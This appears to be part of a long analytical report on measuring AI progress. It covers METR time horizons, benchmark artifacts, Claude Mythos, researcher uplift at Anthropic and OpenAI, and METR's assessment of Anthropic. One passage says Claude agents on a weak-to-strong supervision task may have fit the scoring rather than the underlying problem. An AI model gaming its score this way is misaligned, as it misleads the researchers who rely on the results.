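### Reasoning models and whether the gain can repeat

The usual explanation for the faster pace is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. This training gradually makes a model better at splitting a problem into steps, checking them and starting again after a mistake. Letting the model write for longer before it answers also becomes worthwhile.

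Scores rose quickly on the kind of problem where this works. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) reported in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from about 5% at the start of 2025 to 25% that autumn. Over the same period, the best score on the FrontierMath problems rose from about 10% to 25%. They noted that these gains came largely without bigger training runs.

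OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has since published data that fit this account. They show the perplexity of the company's models, which measures how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, and lower is better. OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, so the results exclude gains from reinforcement learning. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have very similar perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period must then have come from reasoning and from training after pretraining.

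This measure also has problems. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so the change could have hidden some improvement if OpenAI didn't correct for it. The company also admits that it tested on a small amount of text, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artifact.

If reinforcement learning caused the speed-up, part of the gain can happen only once. Suppose a company spends 1% of its training compute on reinforcement learning and triples its total compute every year. If it raises the share to 50% in one year, reinforcement learning gets 150 times as much compute. The next year, that compute can grow at most sixfold, even if the company stops pretraining. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 for this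 reason. One commenter thought the slowdown had already begun, because 80% time horizons seemed to have returned to their old slope after OpenAI's o3, though from a higher level.

Growth in the capability index hadn't slowed by September 2026. But that doesn't prove that reinforcement learning can still produce large gains, because pretraining had started to improve again. Zvi reports falling perplexity from GPT-5.3 onwards and a very large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. It's quite possible that gains from reinforcement learning were shrinking while gains from pretraining grew, but the index can't show this because it measures only total progress.

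### Time horizons and where the line starts

The time horizons METR measures have also grown faster in recent years, but how much faster depends on which model the trend starts from. The table shows the doubling times from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*. The last column applies each one to Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon, which was about five hours in November 2025.

| Models counted | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
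|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 21 hours |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 42 hours |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 115 hours |

The shortest estimate of the doubling time is probably too short, because part of the apparent speed-up is a recovery from a slow year. GPT-4o was well below the 196-day trend in May 2024, so a line that starts that year starts from a low point. Between GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled about every 99 days. If GPT-4o had been on trend, reaching the same horizon by the same date would have required a doubling only every 132 days.

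The time-horizon scale also exaggerates the progress of 2024. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. It found that among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

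Models moved through most of that easy range in 2024. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) puts o1's horizon at 40 minutes in December 2024. The horizon doubled about every 75 days between GPT-4o, at 6 minutes, and o1. In the harder range, from o1 to Claude Opus 4.5, it doubled about every 122 days. That is still much faster than every 196 days, so progress sped up even after Fithian's correction, though by less than it would have with a doubling time of 89 days.

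Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, tests a forecast she made before the results were known. In January 2026, she predicted that the best model at the end of the year would have a horizon of 24 hours, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours in February. Cotra concluded that her forecast was much too low, although she didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally.

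METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon runs from about 5 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which is about eleven months of progress at the fastest pace in the table and nearly two years at the slowest. METR's David Rein said, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." To set an upper limit on a model's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the model usually fails, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones in the suite. METR also had to guess how long a person would take on many of the long tasks.

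Small decisions in the analysis also matter more now. When METR corrected a mistake in its fitting method in March 2026, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20% and those of older models by less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or a month of progress. Because the correction mostly affects the newest models, it also makes the trend slightly less steep. METR doesn't have the staff to test every release, so its series has gaps where people most want data.

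### METR's update of November 2026

METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure". The update covers publicly available models and focuses on abilities that would help automate AI research.

Kinniment and colleagues kept METR's basic method but added tasks that would take a person far longer than those in the old suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that progress was still exponential on some abilities, mainly those where a computer can check the result. That supports the view that the faster pace has held since 2024, but it isn't evidence of a further acceleration.

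The models did much worse at tasks that call for judgment. In one test, they designed new evaluations for AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another, the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results show that progress on checkable tasks hasn't carried over fully to other research skills, but they can't show how quickly those skills are improving. A model that improves but still produces no useful designs gets the same score as before, so a test that is too hard hides progress, as does one that is too easy. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the "normal technology" argument, welcomed the more creative tests and said the models' failures didn't surprise him.

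Nine days later, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested the trend from outside METR. METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, usually the average of the successful attempts. The check accounted for uncertainty in these times and included failed attempts and tasks that no human finished. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons changed more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them up or down by a factor of 2.3.

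It makes sense that the trend holds up better. If every human time is too short by half, every model's horizon is too short by half, and the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with the length of the task can change the trend. ErnestScribbler names one that he couldn't test without more data from METR. Stronger people may have done the harder tasks and finished sooner than typical professionals would, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are. In that case METR would be underestimating the newest models, and real progress would be faster than the published trend.

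### How a false acceleration can arise

When scores on a benchmark are close to 100%, small changes can look large. On a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI, going from 50% to 51% implies a gain of 0.2 index points, while going from 98% to 99% implies 3.5 points, or nearly three months of progress at 15 points a year. On a test of 100 questions, that larger gain takes only one more correct answer. Combining 41 benchmarks greatly reduces this effect, but it matters whenever someone announces a breakthrough on a single test.

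Mistakes in a benchmark usually make progress look slower at first. If 5% of the official answers are wrong, a perfect model scores 95%, and progress seems to stop there. When somebody corrects the answers, the next model appears to improve suddenly. METR removed flawed tasks from its suite in the same revision that added longer ones, which is another reason not to compare doubling times from the old and new suites.

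Companies can also train their models for the tests, without necessarily cheating. Reinforcement learning needs problems that a computer can grade, and most benchmarks consist of such problems. A company that puts more effort into coding will gain faster on coding benchmarks, even if its models improve at the old pace in everything else. Bengio and colleagues warn that such gains don't always carry over to real applications. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work inside AI companies is growing every month.

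More computation per answer has a similar effect. Having Minerva write 64 solutions to each MATH problem raised its score by half, with no change to the model. If companies let their models think for longer with every release, scores will rise faster than the models improve. Users who pay for the extra computation do get more capable systems. But each further tenfold increase in computation costs ten times as much, so companies can't keep adding it at that rate for many years unless running the models gets cheaper as quickly.

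Finally, a company's progress will speed up while it is catching up, even if progress across the field doesn't. For example, if the best model's score rises from 150 to 165 in a year and a rival's rises from 140 to 165, the rival gains 25 points, two-thirds more than the leader. Once it has caught up, the rival can keep that pace only by advancing the frontier itself.

### Claude Mythos Preview

People disagree most about these effects in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. It was strikingly good at breaking into computer systems. Todd reports that it represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's capability index, but outside estimates of its score on Epoch AI's index are about 161, which is on trend.

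Both measurements use the same data, as a commenter on the essay pointed out. The outside estimate is Anthropic's score converted to Epoch AI's scale. The two seem to contradict each other because they compare Mythos with different models. Mythos was well ahead of Anthropic's earlier models and roughly where one would have expected the best model from any company to be. Starting from GPT-5's 150 and adding 15 points a year gives 160 for April 2026, one point below the estimate of 161. Todd adds that 161 is probably slightly too high, because Anthropic seems to have set its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

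So Mythos was neither a jump in the field's best score nor the start of faster growth in it. The record rose from Mythos's estimated 161 to GPT-6 Astra's 167 five months later, again about 15 points a year.

Time horizons make Mythos look more unusual. Based on its index score, Todd expected Mythos to have a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. But the longest task in METR's suite at the time took 30 hours, and METR could say only that the true figure was at least 16 hours. So Todd suggested watching the 80% horizon, which should be about six hours if the model was as far ahead as it seemed. The chart that Naam reproduces shows an 80% horizon of four hours.

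Mythos's 80% horizon of four hours is shorter than Todd's figure but much longer than that of Claude Opus 4.6, which was about one hour. The horizon therefore doubled twice in two months. At one doubling every 89 days, that would have taken six months, so Mythos arrived about four months early. METR's estimates can be off by a factor of two, which is one doubling, or about three months, so the lead could be anywhere from one to seven months. The 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was also, if anything, slightly below trend, which makes the increase after it look bigger.

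Todd thought the most likely explanations were chance, Anthropic catching up, or an unusually large training run. Mythos cost users about five times as much as the previous model, which suggests it was about five times bigger. Training a model five times bigger on the same data takes five times the computation, which is roughly how much the computation used to train frontier models normally grows in a year. A company can't make its models five times bigger every two months, so if size is the explanation, Mythos was a one-time jump and Anthropic's progress should have returned to its old pace afterwards.

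Later models can settle that, but slowly. If the old slope was 15 points a year and the new one is 63% steeper, lines with those slopes would move apart by about nine and a half points a year after a jump. The gap between them would take around six months to grow as large as the error on one score. By autumn 2026, Anthropic had released only a few models since Mythos. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone who looked only at the public models could reasonably see a single step at Mythos and an unchanged pace otherwise.

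Unreleased models can shorten the wait because they show how capable the company's models already are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included such models and estimated that Anthropic's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that it included three unreleased models. Zvi thinks these extra data points rule out the single step.

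Progress may have both jumped and continued on a steeper slope. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph in several ways and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fits the points quite well. This is one person's refit of a published chart, done with the help of an Anthropic model, and it adds no new data. But it does show how much of a line's steepness can come from the jump, since a single line fitted through both the jump and the later points overstates the slope.

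Internal scores are also hard to compare with public ones, because companies usually finish a model some time before they release it. If a chart dates public models by release and internal ones by completion, the internal ones appear too early. At 15 points a year, a two-month difference amounts to two and a half points, enough to make a short series curve upwards at the end. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's warning that the baseline, Anthropic's pace from 2023 to 2025, may have been unusually low. Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. They will be able to check the scores once Anthropic releases models of the same strength and Epoch AI tests them alongside other companies' models.

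## How much AI speeds up AI researchers

A capability score can rise faster for many reasons, but if AI itself is the cause, researchers should be getting noticeably more done with it. *Research uplift* is the number of times more productive a researcher is with AI than without it, so an uplift of 2 means twice the work in the same time. Uplift is hard to measure because hardly anyone at an AI company now works without AI, so nearly every estimate compares real work with a guess about what would have happened otherwise. The weakest evidence only measures how much of the work AI did. The strongest comes from trials that randomly choose the tasks people may use AI for, and those trials have become harder to run as AI has improved.

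### Shares of the work

The best-known figure is from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), which reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets the model write and run programs itself. The 80% figure covers only production code, while an earlier estimate of 90% or more by Anthropic's leaders also counted scripts and experimental code. If anything, 80% is too low, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude wrote, and some of the lines not credited to Claude come from automatic code generators.

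The share of code that Claude writes is weak evidence of how much it speeds up the work. An engineer who used to write 100 lines a day might now write 20 and have Claude write the other 80, spending the time she saves on instructing Claude and checking its work. Or she might still write 100 lines while Claude adds 400. Claude's share is 80% in both cases, but the total output is unchanged in the first and five times as high in the second.

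Anthropic's figures on who leads the research have the same weakness. *2027*, a blog post about self-improving AI by The Random Archivist, reports that Claude led fewer than 1% of the research tasks Anthropic measured in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude at least collaborated with the researchers in more than 90% of tasks. People still supervise the work Claude "leads", and Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks. If the tasks Claude led in August used to take up 26% of the researchers' time and now take none, and nothing else got faster, the researchers would finish their old work in 74% of the time, an uplift of 1.35. The real figure could be well above that, because Claude also helps with the other tasks, or below it, because supervision takes time.

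### What researchers think they gain

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, counting only projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and METR has found that programmers can overestimate their gains from AI.

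METR (2026) was harsher about a survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report a month earlier, concluding that the survey's results provided little evidence about the level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys.

OpenAI asked its research staff what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of their team's computing power. According to the news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, 101 people responded.

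These answers imply an uplift, but its size depends on how output grows with headcount. If losing the agents would hurt a team as much as losing 40% of its people, then 60 people with agents do as much as 100 without, and each person would be 1.67 times as productive. But the last people to join a team usually add less than the first. If output grows only with the square root of headcount, losing 40% of the people reduces output by 23%, and the implied uplift is 1.3.

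Someone who believed in a fourfold gain should have been willing to give up 75% of their colleagues to keep frontier agents. Either OpenAI's researchers gain much less from AI than Anthropic's researchers believe they gain themselves, or they understood the question differently. Some may have assumed they could still use slightly older agents, since OpenAI asked only about frontier ones. They may also have been reluctant to give up colleagues, even hypothetically.

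### Why eight times the code may mean twice the uplift

Counts of output come from records, so they don't depend on people's memories or estimates. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The amount had been flat for the four years to 2024. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write, but it still calls the eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

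One reason is that coding is only part of research. Suppose a project takes ten days, with five spent on coding and five on everything else, such as choosing the idea, waiting for the experiment and working out what the result means. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the coding takes half a day and the whole project takes 5.5 days, which is 1.8 times faster. Even instant coding would make the project only twice as fast.

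The researcher in this example also finishes 1.8 times as many projects in a year, and so writes 1.8 times as much code. Anthropic's engineers merge eight times as much code as before. Unless the rest of their work has sped up almost as much, they must be writing far more code per project, because code now takes so little effort to write. In April 2026, for instance, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one kind of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic had been putting the work off, so the fixes were presumably worth much less to it than four years of an engineer's time.

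Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded from the eightfold figure that, under standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone plausibly make individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive. His analysis appears in METR's *Notes*, a collection of informal research updates.

A simple model from economics shows how eight can turn into about two. Let $C$ be the amount of code, $R$ the amount of other research work, and $a$ the share of working time that goes into code. Output is

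$$Y = C^{a} R^{1-a}$$

In this model, the best share of time to spend on coding stays the same however fast coding gets, so $R$ doesn't change. If $C$ rises eightfold, output rises by a factor of $8^a$.

| Share of time spent on code | Uplift if useful code rises 8-fold | Uplift if useful code rises 4-fold |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| A third | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Half | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Two-thirds | 4.0 | 2.5 |

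The last column applies if Claude needs twice as many lines as a person to do the same thing. Lines also vary in quality. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though some disagreed.

The model may overestimate the uplift, because it assumes researchers can keep replacing thinking with more code. If every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions, the ten-day example applies instead, and someone who spends a third of their time coding could gain at most a factor of 1.5 from faster coding. So an uplift above 2 depends on how well extra code can replace other work, and we can't tell that from the number of lines.

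More code can also make review a bottleneck. At Anthropic, people couldn't review code as quickly as Claude wrote it, so the company now has Claude check proposed changes before they are merged. Anthropic tested this on past claude.ai incidents and found that the automatic review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them.

OpenAI's counts mostly measure how much its researchers use AI. OpenAI reported that in mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for every human workday. By October, it was using 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. At list prices, the median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports that the output of the typical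 research employee's agents has risen 124-fold since December.

An agent that runs for eight hours can produce a week's worth of work or nothing at all, so none of this measures how much AI speeds up researchers. The number of experiments per researcher is a closer measure. It reached a record in August, but OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot.

### Tests with a fixed goal

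Researchers can compare different models on the same work by giving them a fixed goal. Anthropic does this with the task that Clark cited, in which Claude speeds up training code that must still pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude's average speed-up rose from about 3 times to about 52 times in eleven months.

The improvement between models is real, but the 52-fold speedup means little by itself. As Anthropic points out, the result depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. If a program wastes 98% of its running time, someone can make it 50 times faster. Engineers have already spent years speeding up the code that trains Claude, so an AI is unlikely to make that code 52 times faster.

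OpenAI ran a similar test on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November 2026. The Random Archivist reports that Astra cut the training time of a small language model by 43% on average, and Sol by 15%. A 43% cut makes training 1.75 times faster. The two companies used different tests, so the thirtyfold gap between Astra's speedup and Mythos's doesn't measure how much better Mythos is.

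That was one of five tests that OpenAI used to rate the models for "AI Self-Improvement". The others were:

- finding out why real OpenAI experiments had failed
- writing a small, fast program for an OpenAI chip
- improving a trained model on a given task with limited time and computing power
- competing in machine-learning contests

OpenAI's system card, which Zvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, rates Astra "High" in this category. Neither Sol nor any model OpenAI had previously released reached that level.

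Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's safety framework, a model was rated "High" if, compared with how researchers worked in 2024, it helped every one of them as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would have. The next level, "Critical", required fully automated research or progress at five times the speed of 2024, sustained for months. A "High" rating therefore only means that a model helps researchers work faster. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports a staff poll that supports the rating, in which 27 of 28 OpenAI researchers said they would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career human engineer together with a 2024 model.

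AI is harder to test on research where the method isn't specified in advance. In April 2026, Anthropic had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an unsolved problem in AI safety. Scores ran from 0%, for doing no better than the weak supervisor, to 100%, for matching a strong model trained on the correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000 in computing.

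People chose the problem and the scoring, but the agents designed every experiment. Their success is impressive, though the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size production models. The agents may have found a solution that fit the scoring better than the underlying problem, which is a common risk when researchers, human or AI, can check their score after each attempt.

Anthropic also tested the models' research judgment. It found 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher took a wrong turn, showed each model the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, chose between the model's suggestion and what the researcher had done. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of these comparisons in November 2025, and Mythos won 64% in April 2026.

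Beating a choice already known to be poor is much easier than having better judgment than a researcher. When Anthropic repeated the test at 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% suggests that the models' judgment is improving. But we can't tell how it compares with a researcher's over a whole project without knowing how often researchers make poor choices.

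An agent without good judgment could still save a researcher months by doing all the engineering on a project, but only if the researcher could find and fix what was wrong with the result.

### Records of everyday work

OpenAI has published the most detailed records of how often agents succeed at the tasks its researchers give them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI counts tasks that agents complete on their own. An agent estimates each task's length and judges whether the attempt succeeded. In September's version of the data, OpenAI excluded sessions whose outcome was unclear.

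The rates vary greatly by type of work. The table combines OpenAI's own figures with others from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian report. Some categories are much broader than others.

| Type of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
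| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

Such large differences make the overall trend hard to interpret, because the success rate also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. For example, researchers might give agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and code for running models. If monitoring rose from 20% to 60% of the tasks, the overall success rate would rise from 36% to 57% even if the agents hadn't improved. The overall rate can also understate improvement, because people may delegate harder tasks as they learn to trust the agents. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the doubling from 23% to 46% doesn't reliably show how much the models improved.

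A success rate also isn't an uplift. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, and they always try an agent first. If it fails, they do the task themselves from scratch. The result depends on how long they spend giving instructions and checking the agent's work:

| Agent's success rate | Average time with 15 minutes of instructing and checking | Average time with an hour of instructing and checking |
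|---|---|---|
| 23% (March) | 2 hours 34 minutes | 3 hours 19 minutes |
| 46% (October) | 1 hour 52 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |

With an hour of checking, the March agent would have slowed the researcher down by 10%. The October agent would have saved time in both cases, with an uplift of 1.15 or 1.6. These figures leave out partial successes, which matter a great deal. An agent that needs two corrections during a day's work isn't working autonomously, but it may still save most of the day. In OpenAI's September data, people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

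Anthropic reports a higher success rate, with Claude succeeding in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another copy of Claude judges that Claude clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The two companies' rates aren't comparable, because the companies would group a short open-ended task and a long routine one differently. Both companies have an interest in reporting high rates, which makes OpenAI's modest 25% for some kinds of coding more believable.

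METR researcher Amy Deng analysed 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from METR's technical staff to see whether they could set an upper limit on the gain in productivity. Such an estimate would be only an upper limit because people give agents many jobs they would never have done by hand, so the hours those jobs would have taken exceed the hours saved.

Records of work also help show what people still do. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that OpenAI's agents produced by August. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One researcher credited Codex with key insights, and another said his idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring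 credited people with every idea they named for both models. These are recollections, but they suggest that AI was beginning to contribute ideas in at least one area by late 2026.

### Sixteen minutes against several hours

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) compared these records with estimates based on benchmarks. It calculated that the tasks agents finish 80% of the time in real work are about 16 minutes long at OpenAI and about nine minutes long at Google. Google DeepMind had published a chart like OpenAI's when it released its Gemini 4 Argon model, but the chart covered only one period.

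Naam then estimated the same horizon from the models' scores on the capability index, using the rule that the horizon doubles with about every five points. The estimates were roughly nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real figure, and six hours for Google, 41 times the real figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was off by more than a hundredfold. Naam concludes that the benchmarks behind forecasts of imminent superintelligence provide little information about real research.

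He adjusted the figure from OpenAI's data upward because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and because the agents' tools sometimes break. If 10% of tasks are impossible, for example, an agent that succeeds on 72% of all tasks has succeeded on 80% of the possible ones. The adjustment makes the gap he found smaller, so it can't be the reason for the gap. But nobody knows exactly how many tasks are impossible.

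OpenAI's success rates allow a rough check. If we treat the two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long and fit METR's curve to both rates, the 80% horizon in October is 16 minutes. The match with Naam's figure is partly luck, since this calculation makes no adjustment. If 10% of the tasks were impossible, the horizon would be 26 minutes, which is much longer but still far too short to close a thirtyfold gap.

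The result of this calculation depends heavily on the choice of 80%. Between March and October, the 80% horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, but the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling about every five months, close to METR's recent trend on benchmarks. Naam is right that the 80% horizon at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than forecasters expected, but someone else could use the same data to argue that progress is fast. Both results are fragile, because a curve through two points can be badly wrong about tasks as short as 16 minutes.

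The most serious objection to Naam's comparison is that METR times skilled people who are new to the project, while a company's own researchers know its code well. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert could be up to ten times faster. If so, a task that takes METR's participants five hours might take an OpenAI researcher half an hour, and the real gap would be about three- or fourfold. OpenAI also estimates the length of its tasks rather than timing people, which adds uncertainty.

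Even a threefold gap would be important, and there is good reason to expect one. METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass SWE-bench's tests. A colleague might likewise send back working code because nobody else could maintain it.

Even if 16 minutes is right, researchers could still gain a lot from agents. They don't need an agent that is right 80% of the time if they can quickly see when it has gone wrong. They can also run several at once, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four at peak times. Naam's comparison is good evidence that AI can't yet be left alone with long research tasks, but much weaker evidence about how fast people can work with AI's help.

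### Randomized trials

For a randomized trial in 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large public software projects they knew well. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. Because chance alone determined which tasks allowed AI, any large difference in time between the two groups of tasks was probably due to the AI.

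The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They had expected it to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This error is the main reason to distrust surveys like Anthropic's. A person who is wrong by that much could report an uplift of 1.2 when the real figure was 0.84.

The slowdown no longer applies. The participants mostly used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which often got a large project's unwritten rules wrong. An unreliable agent can easily take more time than it saves, as the example with an hour of checking shows. The result also applied only to experts working on familiar code. Someone new to a project has much more to gain from a tool that can explain it.

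METR began a larger trial later in 2025. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI among participants from the first trial and 4% less among new recruits, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no gain. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed programmers up materially and that the true gain was probably larger than in the raw data.

The raw figures are probably too low because some programmers refused to join the trial rather than work without AI, and others left out the tasks they expected AI to help with most.

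Suppose a programmer has ten one-hour tasks. AI makes five of them three times faster and doesn't help with the rest. If the programmer keeps the five that AI speeds up out of the trial, METR will find no effect, although AI would have cut the total time for all ten by a third. The problem gets worse as AI gets better, because programmers lose more by working without it on half of the tasks in the trial.

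METR also had trouble measuring time because many programmers now run agents on several tasks at once. Someone who starts four tasks together and finishes them all two hours later has spent half an hour on each, but timing each task separately gives two hours. METR now considers this design unreliable and has been looking at alternatives, including automatic analysis of transcripts.

A trial could avoid both problems by randomly assigning whole teams to work with or without the newest agents for several months and comparing what they achieve. The trial would be expensive, and a company in close competition has little reason to slow down half of its researchers. But it would count the time that teams spend waiting for experiments and competing for computers, which METR's trials of single programming tasks leave out.

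## What caused the faster progress measured at Anthropic

Without a trial of whole teams, researchers can still measure how fast a company's models are improving and then look for the cause. METR did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. In the assessment it released on 5 November, it estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI had probably caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can check part of the evidence for the doubling, but very little of the evidence that AI caused it.

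### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mainly for analysing data. Zvi quotes METR's summary of what Anthropic shared, which included:

- internal benchmark and AECI scores for unreleased models
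- past figures on the efficiency of Anthropic's training methods
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and which staff had contributed to which advances
- lines of code, staff surveys and spending on AI agents
- documents about research that AI had done by itself

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics but not the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused to share data in a few cases. METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. So it could examine Anthropic's scores for those models but couldn't freely test the models itself.

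In exchange, Anthropic could remove any non-public information before publication. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information, and whether its findings depended on the missing material. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR, Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

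Zvi infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it could publish. That may be true, but much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and neither METR's researchers nor Anthropic's were sure how to combine it. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgment far more than is ideal.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving

METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote its conclusion that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. The assessment contains several estimates of the speed-up:

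| Estimate | Pace since October 2025 compared with before |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores under other analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95% interval covers the scatter in the scores under METR's main method of analysis. Other analysis choices widen the range, and at its low end Anthropic has hardly sped up. METR's overall judgment also draws on the evidence that Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't work out how METR got from the first three rows to the last.

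Including unreleased models raises METR's estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a speed-up of 1.7, and according to Infobae, METR says its own figure is higher because it includes newer models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. The three aren't fully independent measurements. dprkay noticed that Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates on METR's graph as public models, and suspects that each shares a pretraining run with the public model it matches.

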